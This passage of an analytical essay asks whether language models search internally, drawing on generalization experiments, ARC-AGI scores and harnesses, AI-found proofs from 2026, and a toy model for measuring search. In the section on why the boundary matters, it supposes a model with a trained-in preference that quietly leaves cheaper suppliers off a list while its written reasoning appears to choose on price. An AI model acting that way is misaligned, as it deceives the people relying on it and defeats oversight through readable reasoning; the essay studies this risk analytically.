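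| Held-back problems | Change on familiar problems | Change on held-back problems |
|---|---|---|
| **Harder instances: logic puzzles** | Up 61 points | Up 53 points |
| **Harder instances: geometry** | Up 31 points | Up 8 points |
| **New combinations of two skills** | Large gains on many single skills, up to nearly 70 points | Little or none in most cases; up 7.5 and 15 points for the two best pairs |
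| **New strategies** | Gains in general, for example 56 points on the rank of a matrix | Still near zero in most cases; down from 70% to 40% on the rank of a matrix |

The design controls what the model saw in the last stage of training, but not what it had read before. The model solved 70% of the "new strategy" problems on matrix rank before that stage, so either the strategy was not new to it or another method worked. The largest gain on "new strategy" problems, 10 points, came from simple problems that the old method could still solve. Sun and colleagues could tell that the label did not fit these problems because they tested the model beforehand and read its solutions.

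They also gave four leading models of early 2025 increasingly complex problems, and accuracy fell from near 100% to nearly zero. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, evidently could do the steps of a suitable method but carried out fewer of them as the problems grew. In the written reasoning for its wrong answers on matrices, the share of text devoted to calculation fell from about 65% at the lowest level of difficulty to below 40% at the highest. It guessed more, although the calculations it still did were more often correct. The drop in accuracy therefore need not mean that the models had memorized small cases.

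Later experiments suggest that the poor results on new combinations depended partly on the subject and the training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports better transfer to combined skills when models write programs that simulate bouncing objects, though transfer to qualitatively new kinds of motion stayed near zero. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) found that models handled new combinations better after reinforcement learning than after training to imitate correct outputs, because imitation made them rely too much on frequent combinations.

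Problems designed to differ from a network's training data may no longer be new in kind if the network has trained on similar ones. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) first trained OLMo3-7B on example solutions to problems from the OMEGA benchmark. The model later solved 45.4% of 500 held-out problems in at least one of 64 attempts when the examples used diverse strategies, compared with 39.4% when the examples were similar to one another. The 500 problems came from the part of OMEGA meant to lie outside the training distribution, but the paper also used other problems from that part for training, so the model had already trained on these kinds of problems, though not on the 500 themselves.

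Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, avoided this problem by training a version of OLMo3-7B only on logic puzzles and testing it on mathematics. The model had learned mathematics earlier, so the experiment tested whether better problem-solving habits carry over. They counted a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts was right:

| Stage of training | Hard olympiad problems solved | Tentative guesses per solution | Times it backtracked per solution |
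|---|---|---|---|
| **After imitating puzzle solutions** | 23% | 2.0 | 0.41 |
| **After reinforcement learning on puzzles** | 29% | 0.6 | 0.08 |

The model solved more problems while visibly trying and rejecting fewer ideas. It improved mostly by carrying out longer chains of calculation and checking. When the researchers added a reward for unusual correct solutions, the model began guessing and backtracking more again, and it solved 36%. On OMEGA's harder instances, this version reached 54.5%, compared with 48.5% after imitation alone. Trying alternatives therefore seems to help on some problems, but a rising score on unfamiliar problems doesn't by itself show that a model is trying more alternatives.

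The leading models are far larger than the ones in these training experiments, so the failures on new strategies may not apply to them.

### Puzzles designed to be new

François Chollet began the ARC-AGI series in 2019 to test how well systems handle tasks they could not prepare for. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by moving every shape one square to the right, and the solver has to apply that rule to another grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The solver has to discover what its actions do and how to win. Wasted moves lower the score, which compares the number of actions the solver takes with the number people need when they first play.

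| Version | Earlier best score | Best score in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **ARC-AGI-1** | 55.5% in the 2024 competition | 98.5% |
| **ARC-AGI-2** | 24% in the 2025 competition | 95.8% |
| **ARC-AGI-3** | 0.51% in March 2026 | 100% |

The 24% comes from ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the competitions. The late 2026 scores come from its *Results*, which lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at the top on all three versions, tied with several other models on the first. Competition entries have to run offline with limited computing power, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of commercial models. Competition scores have also improved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of this year's ARC-AGI-2 competition reached 91.25% on hidden puzzles.

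Networks can't memorize individual test puzzles as long as the puzzles stay hidden, and ARC Prize (2026) likewise states that its hidden games "can't be memorized". But developers can still train a network on the public games or on thousands of imitations. Some models have correctly named the colors of a puzzle when the prompt gave only numbers, which is one sign of such training. A sudden jump in scores is a weaker sign. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did much better on ARC-AGI-3 than earlier models, The Decoder called targeted training a plausible factor and noted that Anthropic had not explained the gain.

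Hidden puzzles can also reuse familiar ideas. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that reached 44% on the public evaluation puzzles after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card. According to Vakde, the public training puzzles contain every concept that the evaluation puzzles need. If so, ARC-AGI-1 mainly tests whether a network can recombine familiar concepts.

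The software around the model, often called a harness, also affects the score. The standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 lets a model keep notes from one move to the next. Another version, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also required the adapter. Faisal reports that the model scored 70.3% without it, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar settings had already tripled an earlier model's scores.

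Some harnesses do part of the planning. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against the game so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% in the official test. The researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which inflates the difference somewhat. They did not change the model's weights, so the improvement cannot be evidence that the network gained a search it had lacked.

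### What training on the test puzzle adds

Many ARC systems use test-time fine-tuning. Before answering a puzzle, they briefly train the network on that puzzle's example pairs, often along with flipped or rotated copies. If the network then succeeds, it may have learned something new, or the training may have helped it use knowledge it already had.

In a controlled experiment from 2025, a researcher tried to tell these apart. The researcher trained systems on 14 simple grid operations, such as flipping a grid or moving its contents up, and tested them on seven others that mostly combined familiar operations. Each system had ten tries at each test task.

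| System | Average success |
|---|---|
| **Language model with test-time fine-tuning** | 90% |
| **Same model without test-time fine-tuning** | About 50% |
| **Same design with no earlier training on text, with fine-tuning and altered copies** | 36% |
| **The same, without altered copies** | About 10% |
| **Small network guiding a search through programs** | 80% |
| **Small network alone** | 10% |

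The language model's earlier training made the largest difference, and the researcher concluded that test-time fine-tuning mostly draws out abilities the network already has. The researcher found no substantial evidence that it teaches new tasks. The experiment used only seven test tasks and a language model of half a billion weights, so the result is suggestive but doesn't establish a general rule.

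The altered copies show how easily training can include a supposedly new task. None of the 14 original training tasks moved the contents of a grid to the left, so a search of them would have found no match for the "move left" task. But some moved the contents to the right, and flipping both grids of such an example turns it into an example of moving left. The system that had no earlier training on text solved "move left" in 90% of attempts when it was trained with altered copies, and never solved it when trained without them.

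The last two rows are the most interesting for the generalization argument. Search raised success on new combinations from 10% to 80%, as one would expect from the argument. But the search ran in a separate program that tried instructions and checked their results, and the network only suggested which instructions to try.

### A verdict on ARC-AGI-3

The games on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% meet the weakest definition of new if the hidden games stayed out of the training data. They probably also count as new combinations of familiar parts, since the designers allowed only basic knowledge that people share. They don't count as problems that nobody had solved before, because people can solve all of them.

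The two definitions the argument needs are harder to satisfy. Hiding the games does not measure how far their solutions are from solutions in the training data, so we don't know whether the games meet the first definition. They meet the second, Chollet's developer-aware standard, only in part. OpenAI's developers presumably did not know the rules of the hidden games, but they knew the format and had studied how to configure their models for it.

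A score of 100% still rules out a table of stored moves, which would not work in an unseen game, and random trial and error, which would take many more actions than people do. GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The score is therefore good evidence that the model and its harness together can work out unfamiliar rules and find efficient plans. For games of this type, that comes close to general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense.

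Solving a new problem is weak evidence that a model searches through candidates, because the model might recognize a familiar type of game and compute a route with a direct algorithm. A score also doesn't measure how much a system searches. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program that has no neural network and searches for rules by design, and it scored only 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

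ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra writing down a game's mechanics as logical rules and planning its actions in its own shorthand, which supports the claim that it plans in text. To support a claim of candidate search, a researcher would need to find at least two plans in that text and a reason for rejecting one, then change the reason and check whether the model's next move changes too. A claim about search within one forward pass would need experiments on the activations, like those on Leela.

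## Judging claims based on newly solved research problems

A correct answer to an open research problem is the strongest evidence that a network did not copy its answer, because no training text contains the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. This reasoning fails if someone had already published a solution that specialists overlooked. Success on a hidden ARC game is weaker evidence because the game may resemble one that the developers used in training.

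A newly solved problem is weaker evidence that the method was new, because a problem can stay open even when the tools for solving it have been published. For example, Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the AI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture used known mathematical tools, though nobody seems to have applied them to this problem before. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

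### Three results from autumn 2026

A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", each with three variables, and a solution has to meet them all. With n variables, there are 2^n possible combinations of true and false. Cook explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) that, under the hypothesis, solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted this with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. For example, a running time of 2^√n would have this form. With 10,000 variables, that is 2^100 steps, compared with 2^10,000 combinations.

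The algorithm also counts the solutions. If the only condition is "a or b or c", seven eighths of all combinations are solutions, so for large n the algorithm cannot be visiting them one at a time. This doesn't show how the model found the algorithm, because a process that tries and rejects thousands of ideas can still produce a method that doesn't test candidates one by one.

According to the paper's provenance statement, an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input, using 14 million output tokens (roughly ten million words). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The statement omits how many ideas failed and whether the tokens came from one run or many.

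It is harder to judge how much of the method was new. The paper has 92 references, ranging from tensor networks to octonions (an eight-dimensional number system), so the model had much published work to build on. According to the site that hosts the paper, people understand only "some parts" of it. OpenAI's model independently refuted the hypothesis at about the same time, which suggests that the solution was within reach of existing tools. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them.

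OpenAI had already released 722 papers on 372 open problems on October 6. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1. Under the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, the real part is always 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that it is never above 7/8, so the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10^16, this bound is about 10^14, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would give about 10^8.

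Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting the numbers that survive a series of exclusions. The paper's stated contribution is making two existing comparison methods compatible. But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer also quote the number theorist Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving this much without proving the whole hypothesis. Combining old methods in a new way can evidently achieve far more than experts expect.

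Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results in the release came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI did not obtain the zeta result with this standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours, so it is not a good example of what one agent does with one prompt.

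The proof of the full hypothesis followed on November 20. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account at length. The proof derives from Stepanov's argument for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov bounded the number of points by building a function that is zero many times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero 50 times over at every point of interest, there are at most 20 such points.

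Repeated zeros of this kind are hard to find among the integers. Alpöge had noticed that two quite different ideas, one of them new, worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting in the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude proposed imitating the repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, it suggested √X lifts, which is 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and reported tens of similar moments.

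People therefore contributed much more here than to the 3-SAT algorithm. Alpöge chose the direction, and his timeline of advances begins with an OpenAI result of October 6 and ends on November 16. Claude's suggestion of √X is impressive, but we can't tell from it whether Claude compared several lengths or thought of this one immediately.

The proof is correct. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the proof and the statement it proves, after dozens of people had compiled the code. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that all 175,187 modules compile and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. But a proof checker examines only the finished proof, so the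 certificate doesn't show how many attempts it took to find it.

### Attempts, selection and kinds of result

A list of solved problems is hard to interpret without the number attempted. When OpenAI announced ten solved problems in August 2026, each at a cost of less than $2,000, Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. OpenAI did publish the number of attempts for its October release. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are 9% of the total. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%.

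A 9% success rate is consistent with a system that has a large but fixed set of methods that work on only some problems. It is also consistent with a general search that ran out of time on the rest. Anyone who infers a general-purpose search from the successes has to explain why the system failed on the other 3,600 problems, or identify a narrower class of problems that it solves reliably.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, noted that one could reasonably ask of earlier results whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection because people had for decades named it in advance as the result to watch for.

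Another safeguard is to use a list of problems that does not depend on the companies' choices. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, during the wave of AI results, which is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

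Based on the same analysis, a system that generates objects and tests them may not explain all the AI results. It might if they were mostly counterexamples, because a counterexample is often a single object that is easy to check. For example, to refute the claim that every odd number above 1 is a prime or a power of a prime, one can try 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 and stop at 15. But among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, the share was 21%.

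Most of these results required something other than testing objects one by one, because such testing cannot prove a statement about infinitely many objects. They may still have come from a search through possible approaches or partial proofs. The proportion of counterexamples also doesn't measure how new the methods were, since a general proof can consist entirely of familiar steps.

Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) contains a good example of a familiar method in an unfamiliar place. A favorite trick of the mathematician Roman Sauer is to replace a geometric space called a manifold with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. He found the trick, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative.

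The model didn't have to invent the trick, which was already in the literature, but it did have to connect it with two problems whose wording presumably gave no hint of it. A system might make that connection by trying and rejecting many other tricks, or it might have learned from millions of papers which techniques go with which features of a problem. Sauer's example is strong evidence of a new combination, but it fits both explanations.

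### Which system does the searching

"Claude found the algorithm" can refer to systems of very different sizes. Each of the four below can search in its own way.

| System | Where it holds the candidates | What rejects them |
|---|---|---|
| **One forward pass** | In the activations | Later layers of the network |
| **A written chain of reasoning** | In the text | The model, as it reads what it has written and continues |
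| **Many sampled attempts with a checker** | In separate answers | A program such as Lean, or a person |
| **A team of agents** | In the tasks that agents receive and the reports they return | Other agents, or the one that coordinates them |

Suppose someone asks a model to find a factor of 391 and show its work. The model divides by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, gets a remainder each time, and then finds that 17 × 23 = 391. The text is a candidate search with seven candidates, six of them rejected. But each forward pass only has to produce the next token, such as a digit of a remainder or the next prime to try. Simple learned rules are enough for that, so the system searches in its written output even if no single pass compares two candidates.

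Sampling requires even less of the network. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of being correct, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^n

Suppose a network has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof on each independent attempt. The chance of getting at least one correct proof is 63% for 100 attempts and 99.3% for 500, and Lean can pick out the correct one. The network generates each attempt without access to the others, but the network and Lean together generate candidates, evaluate them and return one that passes. If the developers publish only that proof, readers may think the search took place inside the network.

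The best-documented search by a team of agents came a few months before the Riemann proof. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had found a new lower bound in work on the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematics to it. Claude first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which together ran 2,400 commands. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens.

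Anthropic also published a list of routes the agents explored, with a verdict on each. One was a "no-go", another turned out to be essentially a known theorem, and a third led to a side result that the agents checked but did not use. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* follows E2, the agent that succeeded. The coordinating Claude had told E2 to develop an idea for bounding the zeros off the critical line. E2 found that the idea did not work, then used the same mathematical object the other way around and reached the result by a route its instructions had not suggested. The work took three and a half hours and 54 messages.

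These records show several candidates, reasons for rejecting most of them, and an output that depends on the one that was kept. To test whether the reasons mattered, researchers could rerun E2 with a false report that the first route had worked, and check whether it still tries the second. However, the transcript omits the model's thinking text, so readers can see which route E2 dropped but not everything it considered in between.

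### Why the boundary matters

People who care mainly about what AI systems can do have good reason to focus on search across tokens. With Ivan Vendrov's figure of 50 serial steps per forward pass, a single sequence of 14 million tokens would allow 700 million steps, each able to use the text written so far. When agents built to search across tokens still mostly failed, one commenter in a discussion of search in language models argued that this kind of search, rather than a hidden search deep in the network, would probably lead to very general AI. The results of 2026 support that expectation, since they came from systems that wrote at great length. In the zeta run, one such system abandoned hundreds of ideas.

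A system that searches in text is also easy to retarget. OpenAI's standard procedure presumably needed only a new problem in the prompt, so nobody first had to find where the network's activations represent a goal.

Researchers who worry about hidden objectives reply that the text is only part of the process. The network determines which candidates are written down and how they are rated, and as Rohin Shah argued about search in general, the result may depend mostly on which plans come up. Suppose a company asks a model to list ten suppliers and choose the cheapest. If training has left the model with a preference for one supplier, it could leave three cheaper ones off the list. The text would compare the listed suppliers correctly, and a reader would conclude that the model had chosen on price.

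This is a serious objection to treating the written criterion as the system's real goal. It is a weaker reason to expect search within the network, because a simple habit of omitting certain names would have the same effect. An internal search for plans that favor the supplier would be more worrying, since it could find new ways to favor the supplier where the habit no longer worked. Researchers would have to vary the situation and examine the activations to tell the two apart, because a longer transcript would not distinguish them.

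The boundary also affects who or what gets credit for a success. Sampling a hundred proofs helps only if the network sometimes proposes something sensible, and one sample may be enough if its first idea is excellent. Developers could measure each part's contribution by giving the same network the same problems under four conditions: with no written reasoning, with one chain of reasoning, with many attempts and a checker, and with a team of agents. Because the weights stay fixed, if the solve rate rises steeply from one condition to the next, search outside the forward pass accounts for much of the difference.

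### From the whole system to a single pass

The zeta run is direct evidence that a whole system searched through candidates. The 3-SAT result is strong but less direct evidence of search. A model that retrieved a stored answer would not need 14 million tokens. The model most likely used them to explore at length, though a long calculation following a single approach would also take many tokens. For the Riemann proof, the system that solved the problem included Alpöge, who had picked the promising direction before Claude took over.

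A defender of the generalization argument might apply it again to individual forward passes. They would say that Claude's reasoning produced text unlike any written before, so each forward pass had a new input, and the passes that produced the best ideas must have contained their own search. The experiments on Leela and on rhyming suggest that some networks plan within a forward pass, so this could be true of Claude too.

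But the inference gets weaker as the steps get smaller. Writing a problem out breaks it into pieces, much as long multiplication reduces an unfamiliar product to single-digit products that anyone can look up. A proof that is new as a whole can consist of millions of steps that each resemble something in the training data. The premise that stored rules fail on new problems then doesn't apply to any single pass, because no pass has to solve the new problem. The passes most likely to need an internal search are those behind a surprising leap, such as the choice of √X, so a researcher looking for such a search should start with the activations in those passes.

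## Deciding whether a continuum makes the argument untestable

A researcher who examines those activations may well find a mixture of learned rules and some comparing of options. Several people who write about search expect such mixtures, because they think search and heuristics differ only in degree. If no line separates the two, it can seem impossible to test which one a network is using.

### Why search seems to shade into heuristics

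In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski imagines varying the resources needed to evaluate an option. If evaluation takes no resources, a search can check every option and return the best. The more resources each evaluation takes, the more carefully the search has to choose what to check. If evaluation takes infinite resources, the search can't check anything and has to produce one good option straight away, which makes it purely a controller. A safecracker with unlimited tries needs no skill, but one whose safe locks forever after a wrong try has to work out the combination from clues. Demski adds that even an ordinary search contains some control, because every evaluation uses computing power and the search has to choose well what to evaluate next.

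Ivan Vendrov agreed that search is a continuum and wrote that "an infinitely efficient search is just optimal control", since such a search never considers a bad action. He still thought the differences along the continuum mattered. Among equally capable systems, he expected those that search more to be more brittle and more likely to go catastrophically wrong in new situations.

The researcher who listed ten substeps of search doubted the distinction for a different reason. A forward pass has a fixed number of steps, so it can't run a loop that continues until it finds a solution. It can only approximate such a search, using a heuristic for each substep. On this view, networks that search and networks that control are both collections of heuristics.

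Heuristics can add up to a search if some of them propose options and others reject them, even if no single heuristic is a search. Similarly, a chess engine compares thousands of positions using only processor operations that add, compare and move numbers, none of which is a search.

One participant in a discussion about finding search in networks expected models to move along the continuum as they became more powerful, from pure heuristics, through "searchy" things, toward general-purpose search. Along the way, their heuristics would apply less well and they would use search for more purposes. Another participant thought that language models mostly run small, highly specialized pieces of search that switch on in the right contexts. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* also describes a spectrum, with direct optimization at one end and amortized optimization at the other.

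These writers measure different things. Demski varies the resources an evaluation requires, Vendrov counts the options a process considers, and the participant in the discussion looks at how often a model searches. A model that rarely searches but considers many options when it does would score high on Vendrov's measure and low on the participant's. Anyone who says that search is a matter of degree should therefore specify which quantity varies.

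### A machine that needs 16 bits

One such quantity can be calculated exactly for an imaginary machine that has to solve 65,536 numbered problems. The answer to each is a random-looking string of 16 bits, and a checker reports only whether a proposed answer is correct. The machine stores the first k bits of every answer. To solve a problem, it looks up those bits and tries possible values for the rest, one at a time, until the checker accepts the string.

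| Bits stored per answer (k) | Memory | Most strings it may have to try | Problems solved if a broken checker accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | None | 65,536 | 0.0015% |
| **4** | 32 KB | 4,096 | 0.024% |
| **8** | 64 KB | 256 | 0.39% |
| **12** | 96 KB | 16 | 6.25% |
| **15** | 120 KB | 2 | 50% |
| **16** | 128 KB | 1 | 100% |

With a working checker, the machine gives the same correct answers in every row. Its optimization power is always 16 bits, because one string in 65,536 is right. The rows differ only in how many of those bits come from memory (k) and how many come from trial (16 − k). The machine in the top row is clearly searching and the one in the bottom row is a lookup table, but search doesn't begin at any particular row in between.

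An observer can't tell from the answers alone which row a machine belongs to, but can find out by changing the checker to accept the first string it receives. The machine then has to rely on what it has stored, and the observer can work out k from the share of problems it still solves.

### New problems and structure

Suppose the machine faces a problem that isn't among the 65,536. It has no stored bits for this problem, so it has to find all 16 by trial. A machine that stored 12 bits of every answer never had to try more than 16 strings before, but may now have to try 65,536. One that stored complete answers and never learned to use the checker can only guess. The generalization argument is at least right that stored answers to other problems don't help here, so a machine that keeps solving new problems must get its bits from somewhere else.

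But they don't have to come from trial. Suppose the answers only looked random, and the answer to problem n is really the remainder when 3n + 7 is divided by 65,536, written in binary. For problem 70,000, the remainder is 13,399. A machine that has learned this formula needs only a few bytes of memory and no checker. A complete account therefore has three sources:

16 bits = bits from memory + bits from structure + bits from trial

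For a new problem, memory supplies nothing. Trial has to supply all 16 bits only if structure supplies nothing either.

Structure can also supply part of the answer. If a formula gives the first ten bits, the machine needs to try at most 64 strings to find the other six. A heuristic that rules out three quarters of the strings supplies two bits. Eight such independent heuristics would supply all 16, much as the overlapping rules in Llama3-8B single out one answer to a subtraction. The third premise of the generalization argument groups lookup tables with heuristics, but in the machine a table fails on any problem it doesn't contain, whereas heuristics fail only when the new problem lacks the structure they use.

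The argument is therefore strongest for problems without usable structure, such as the game based on SHA-256. For most problems, nobody knows in advance how much usable structure there is. 3-SAT, for example, turned out to have more than most researchers had assumed.

### The same trade in real programs

Programs that solve puzzles also trade memory for search. Holte, in *Korf’s Conjecture and the Future of Abstraction-based Heuristics*, discusses a program that solves Rubik's Cube with a relative of A*. The program uses a table for a simplified cube whose corner pieces all look alike. For each position of the simplified cube, the table lists the number of moves to the solution. The real cube never needs fewer moves, so the table works like the estimate that ignores the walls of a maze. Richard Korf, who wrote the program, conjectured that

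m · t = n

where m is the number of entries in the table, t is the average number of positions the program examines, and n is the number it would examine without a table. Doubling the table halves the search. (Korf later replaced m with m/(1 + log m).) The exchange rate is different in the 16-bit machine, where storing one more bit of every answer halves the search, whether that means doubling the memory from one bit to two or adding a fifteenth to it at the end.

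A puzzle's structure can allow a better trade than this. In the Towers of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, a table for some number of disks also helps with twice as many, because the program can look up each half of the disks separately and add the two results. Holte reports even better scaling for a puzzle about sorting a stack of pancakes by flipping the top part. Going from 20 pancakes to 40 multiplies the number of possible stacks by more than 10^29, but a program that used one table repeatedly generated only 120 times as many positions.

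*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade between computation in training and computation during play for learned programs. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. As in AlphaZero, a tree search used the network's suggestions to choose moves. On the largest board, a tenfold increase in training computation allowed about 15 times less computation during play with no loss of strength, until the search was down to a single position.

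Jones was surprised at first, having expected that much less computation would be needed during play than during training for the same improvement. His explanation was that a search during play only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all positions. Hubinger and colleagues used the same contrast in their argument for mesa-optimizers.

Two Hex programs with the same rating can thus differ greatly in how much they search. Jones varied how much the networks trained but not how unfamiliar the positions were. The result therefore supports the claim that more training can replace some search, but it doesn't show that novelty increases the need for search.

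### A difference of degree is still a difference

Philosophers have discussed this kind of problem since antiquity as the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, but removing all of them does. Philosophers still disagree about whether there is a hidden boundary, but we can know that 10,000 grains are more than ten without finding one.

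In the same way, no experiment can settle whether a machine that stores 15 bits and tries two strings "really" searches. Breaking the checker does show, however, that a machine with four stored bits relies on trial more than a machine with 12. The continuum makes the yes-or-no question unanswerable for some systems in the middle, but we can still compare systems or conditions. For example, "This network relies more on search when problems are less familiar" is a comparison that could be false.

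The degree of search also affects how easily a machine can be retargeted. If the checker is replaced with one that accepts a different string for each problem, a machine with no stored bits will still find the right string every time, so it is fully retargetable. A machine with 15 stored bits can reach only two of the 65,536 strings for any problem, so it will almost always fail. Rohin Shah raised the same doubt about retargeting a network's search. A researcher who finds a small amount of search in a network should therefore not predict that it will behave like a machine that tries every possibility.

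Vague terms make this mistake easy. One of the researchers behind "Risks from Learned Optimization" commented on *Selection vs Control* that their biggest worry about whether mesa-optimizer concerns were legitimate was how vague everything was. Measuring a quantity reduces that worry even if nobody ever agrees on a boundary.

### How the argument becomes circular

A worse problem arises when people define a term by the result they want to explain. Vendrov came close to this when he explained that "search" meant behaving as if iterating over solutions, especially off the training distribution. An observer would presumably recognize such behavior by the good solutions a system finds in unfamiliar situations. But then the claim that networks need search to solve unfamiliar problems is true by definition. Even the machine that uses the formula 3n + 7 would count as searching, because it gives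 the same answers as trying every string.

Vendrov's description could avoid circularity by specifying a behavior other than success. For example, unlike the formula, a process that iterates over solutions should slow down when there are more options to try, or miss a good option if it runs out of time before reaching it.

The definition of "novel" can also make the argument untestable. If a problem counts as novel only when heuristics can't solve it, the third premise of the generalization argument can't be false, because any problem found to have been solved by heuristics would not count as novel.

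An exchange in the comments on *Selection vs Control* shows the temptation to choose definitions that make a claim true. One commenter suggested that complicated tasks require some kind of search. Another asked whether a fairly complex direct algorithm, such as the fast Fourier transform (a quick method for breaking a signal into waves), would count as search, and how sophisticated a system could become without searching. The second commenter then asked how to define "search" and "sophisticated" so that the answer is "not very sophisticated", which is always possible for someone free to choose both definitions afterwards.

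Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, held that a scientific theory has to rule out something that people could observe, and he objected to rescuing a refuted theory by changing what its words mean. Someone who claims that all swans are white, and then denies that a black one is a swan, is only defining the word "swan". Similarly, a defender of the generalization argument who learns that a maze network closes dead ends can reply that closing dead ends is a kind of search, or that the mazes weren't really new. Either reply is fair if it follows from a definition the defender already gave. But if the defender can invent a definition in response to each finding, no finding could count against the argument.

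The same researcher who worried about vagueness expected a selection process to keep choosing outputs that suit its objective even when it receives a very different input, while a controller seemed more likely to stop working. The researcher had little confidence in this claim, and it may well be wrong. To test it, researchers must first identify selection processes by their mechanism, because identifying them by their success on strange inputs would accidentally make the claim true by definition.

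### A version that could fail

To make a testable claim, a researcher has to fix four things before running the experiment:

- **A measure of search.** The broken checker suggests one, which compares the network's results with and without its evaluation of candidates.
- **A measure of novelty.** The most suitable is distance from the training problems in the steps of the solution, for problems that nobody prepared the network to solve.
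- **A rival explanation.** This should be a particular direct algorithm or set of heuristics that predicts the network's answers, including its mistakes.
- **A threshold.** The researcher states how large an effect would support the claim.

The measure of search can be written as

dependence on evaluation = log₂ (share of problems solved / share solved with evaluation disabled)

For the 16-bit machine, this gives exactly the number of bits that trial supplies. The table compares three machines on the original problems and on new ones. The "disabled" figures come from a checker that accepts everything.

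| Machine | Familiar problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| **Stores 12 bits, tries the rest** | Solves 100%, or 6.25% with the checker disabled. Dependence: 4 bits | Solves 100%, or 0.0015% with the checker disabled. Dependence: 16 bits |
| **Stores complete answers** | Solves 100% either way. Dependence: 0 bits | Solves almost none |
| **Uses a formula** | Solves 100% either way. Dependence: 0 bits | Solves 100% either way. Dependence: 0 bits |

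The testable version of the generalization argument predicts that a network which keeps solving problems as they become less familiar will depend more on evaluating candidates, like the machine in the top row. This has some precedent in people, who tend to plan more when a task is new, as *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* notes.

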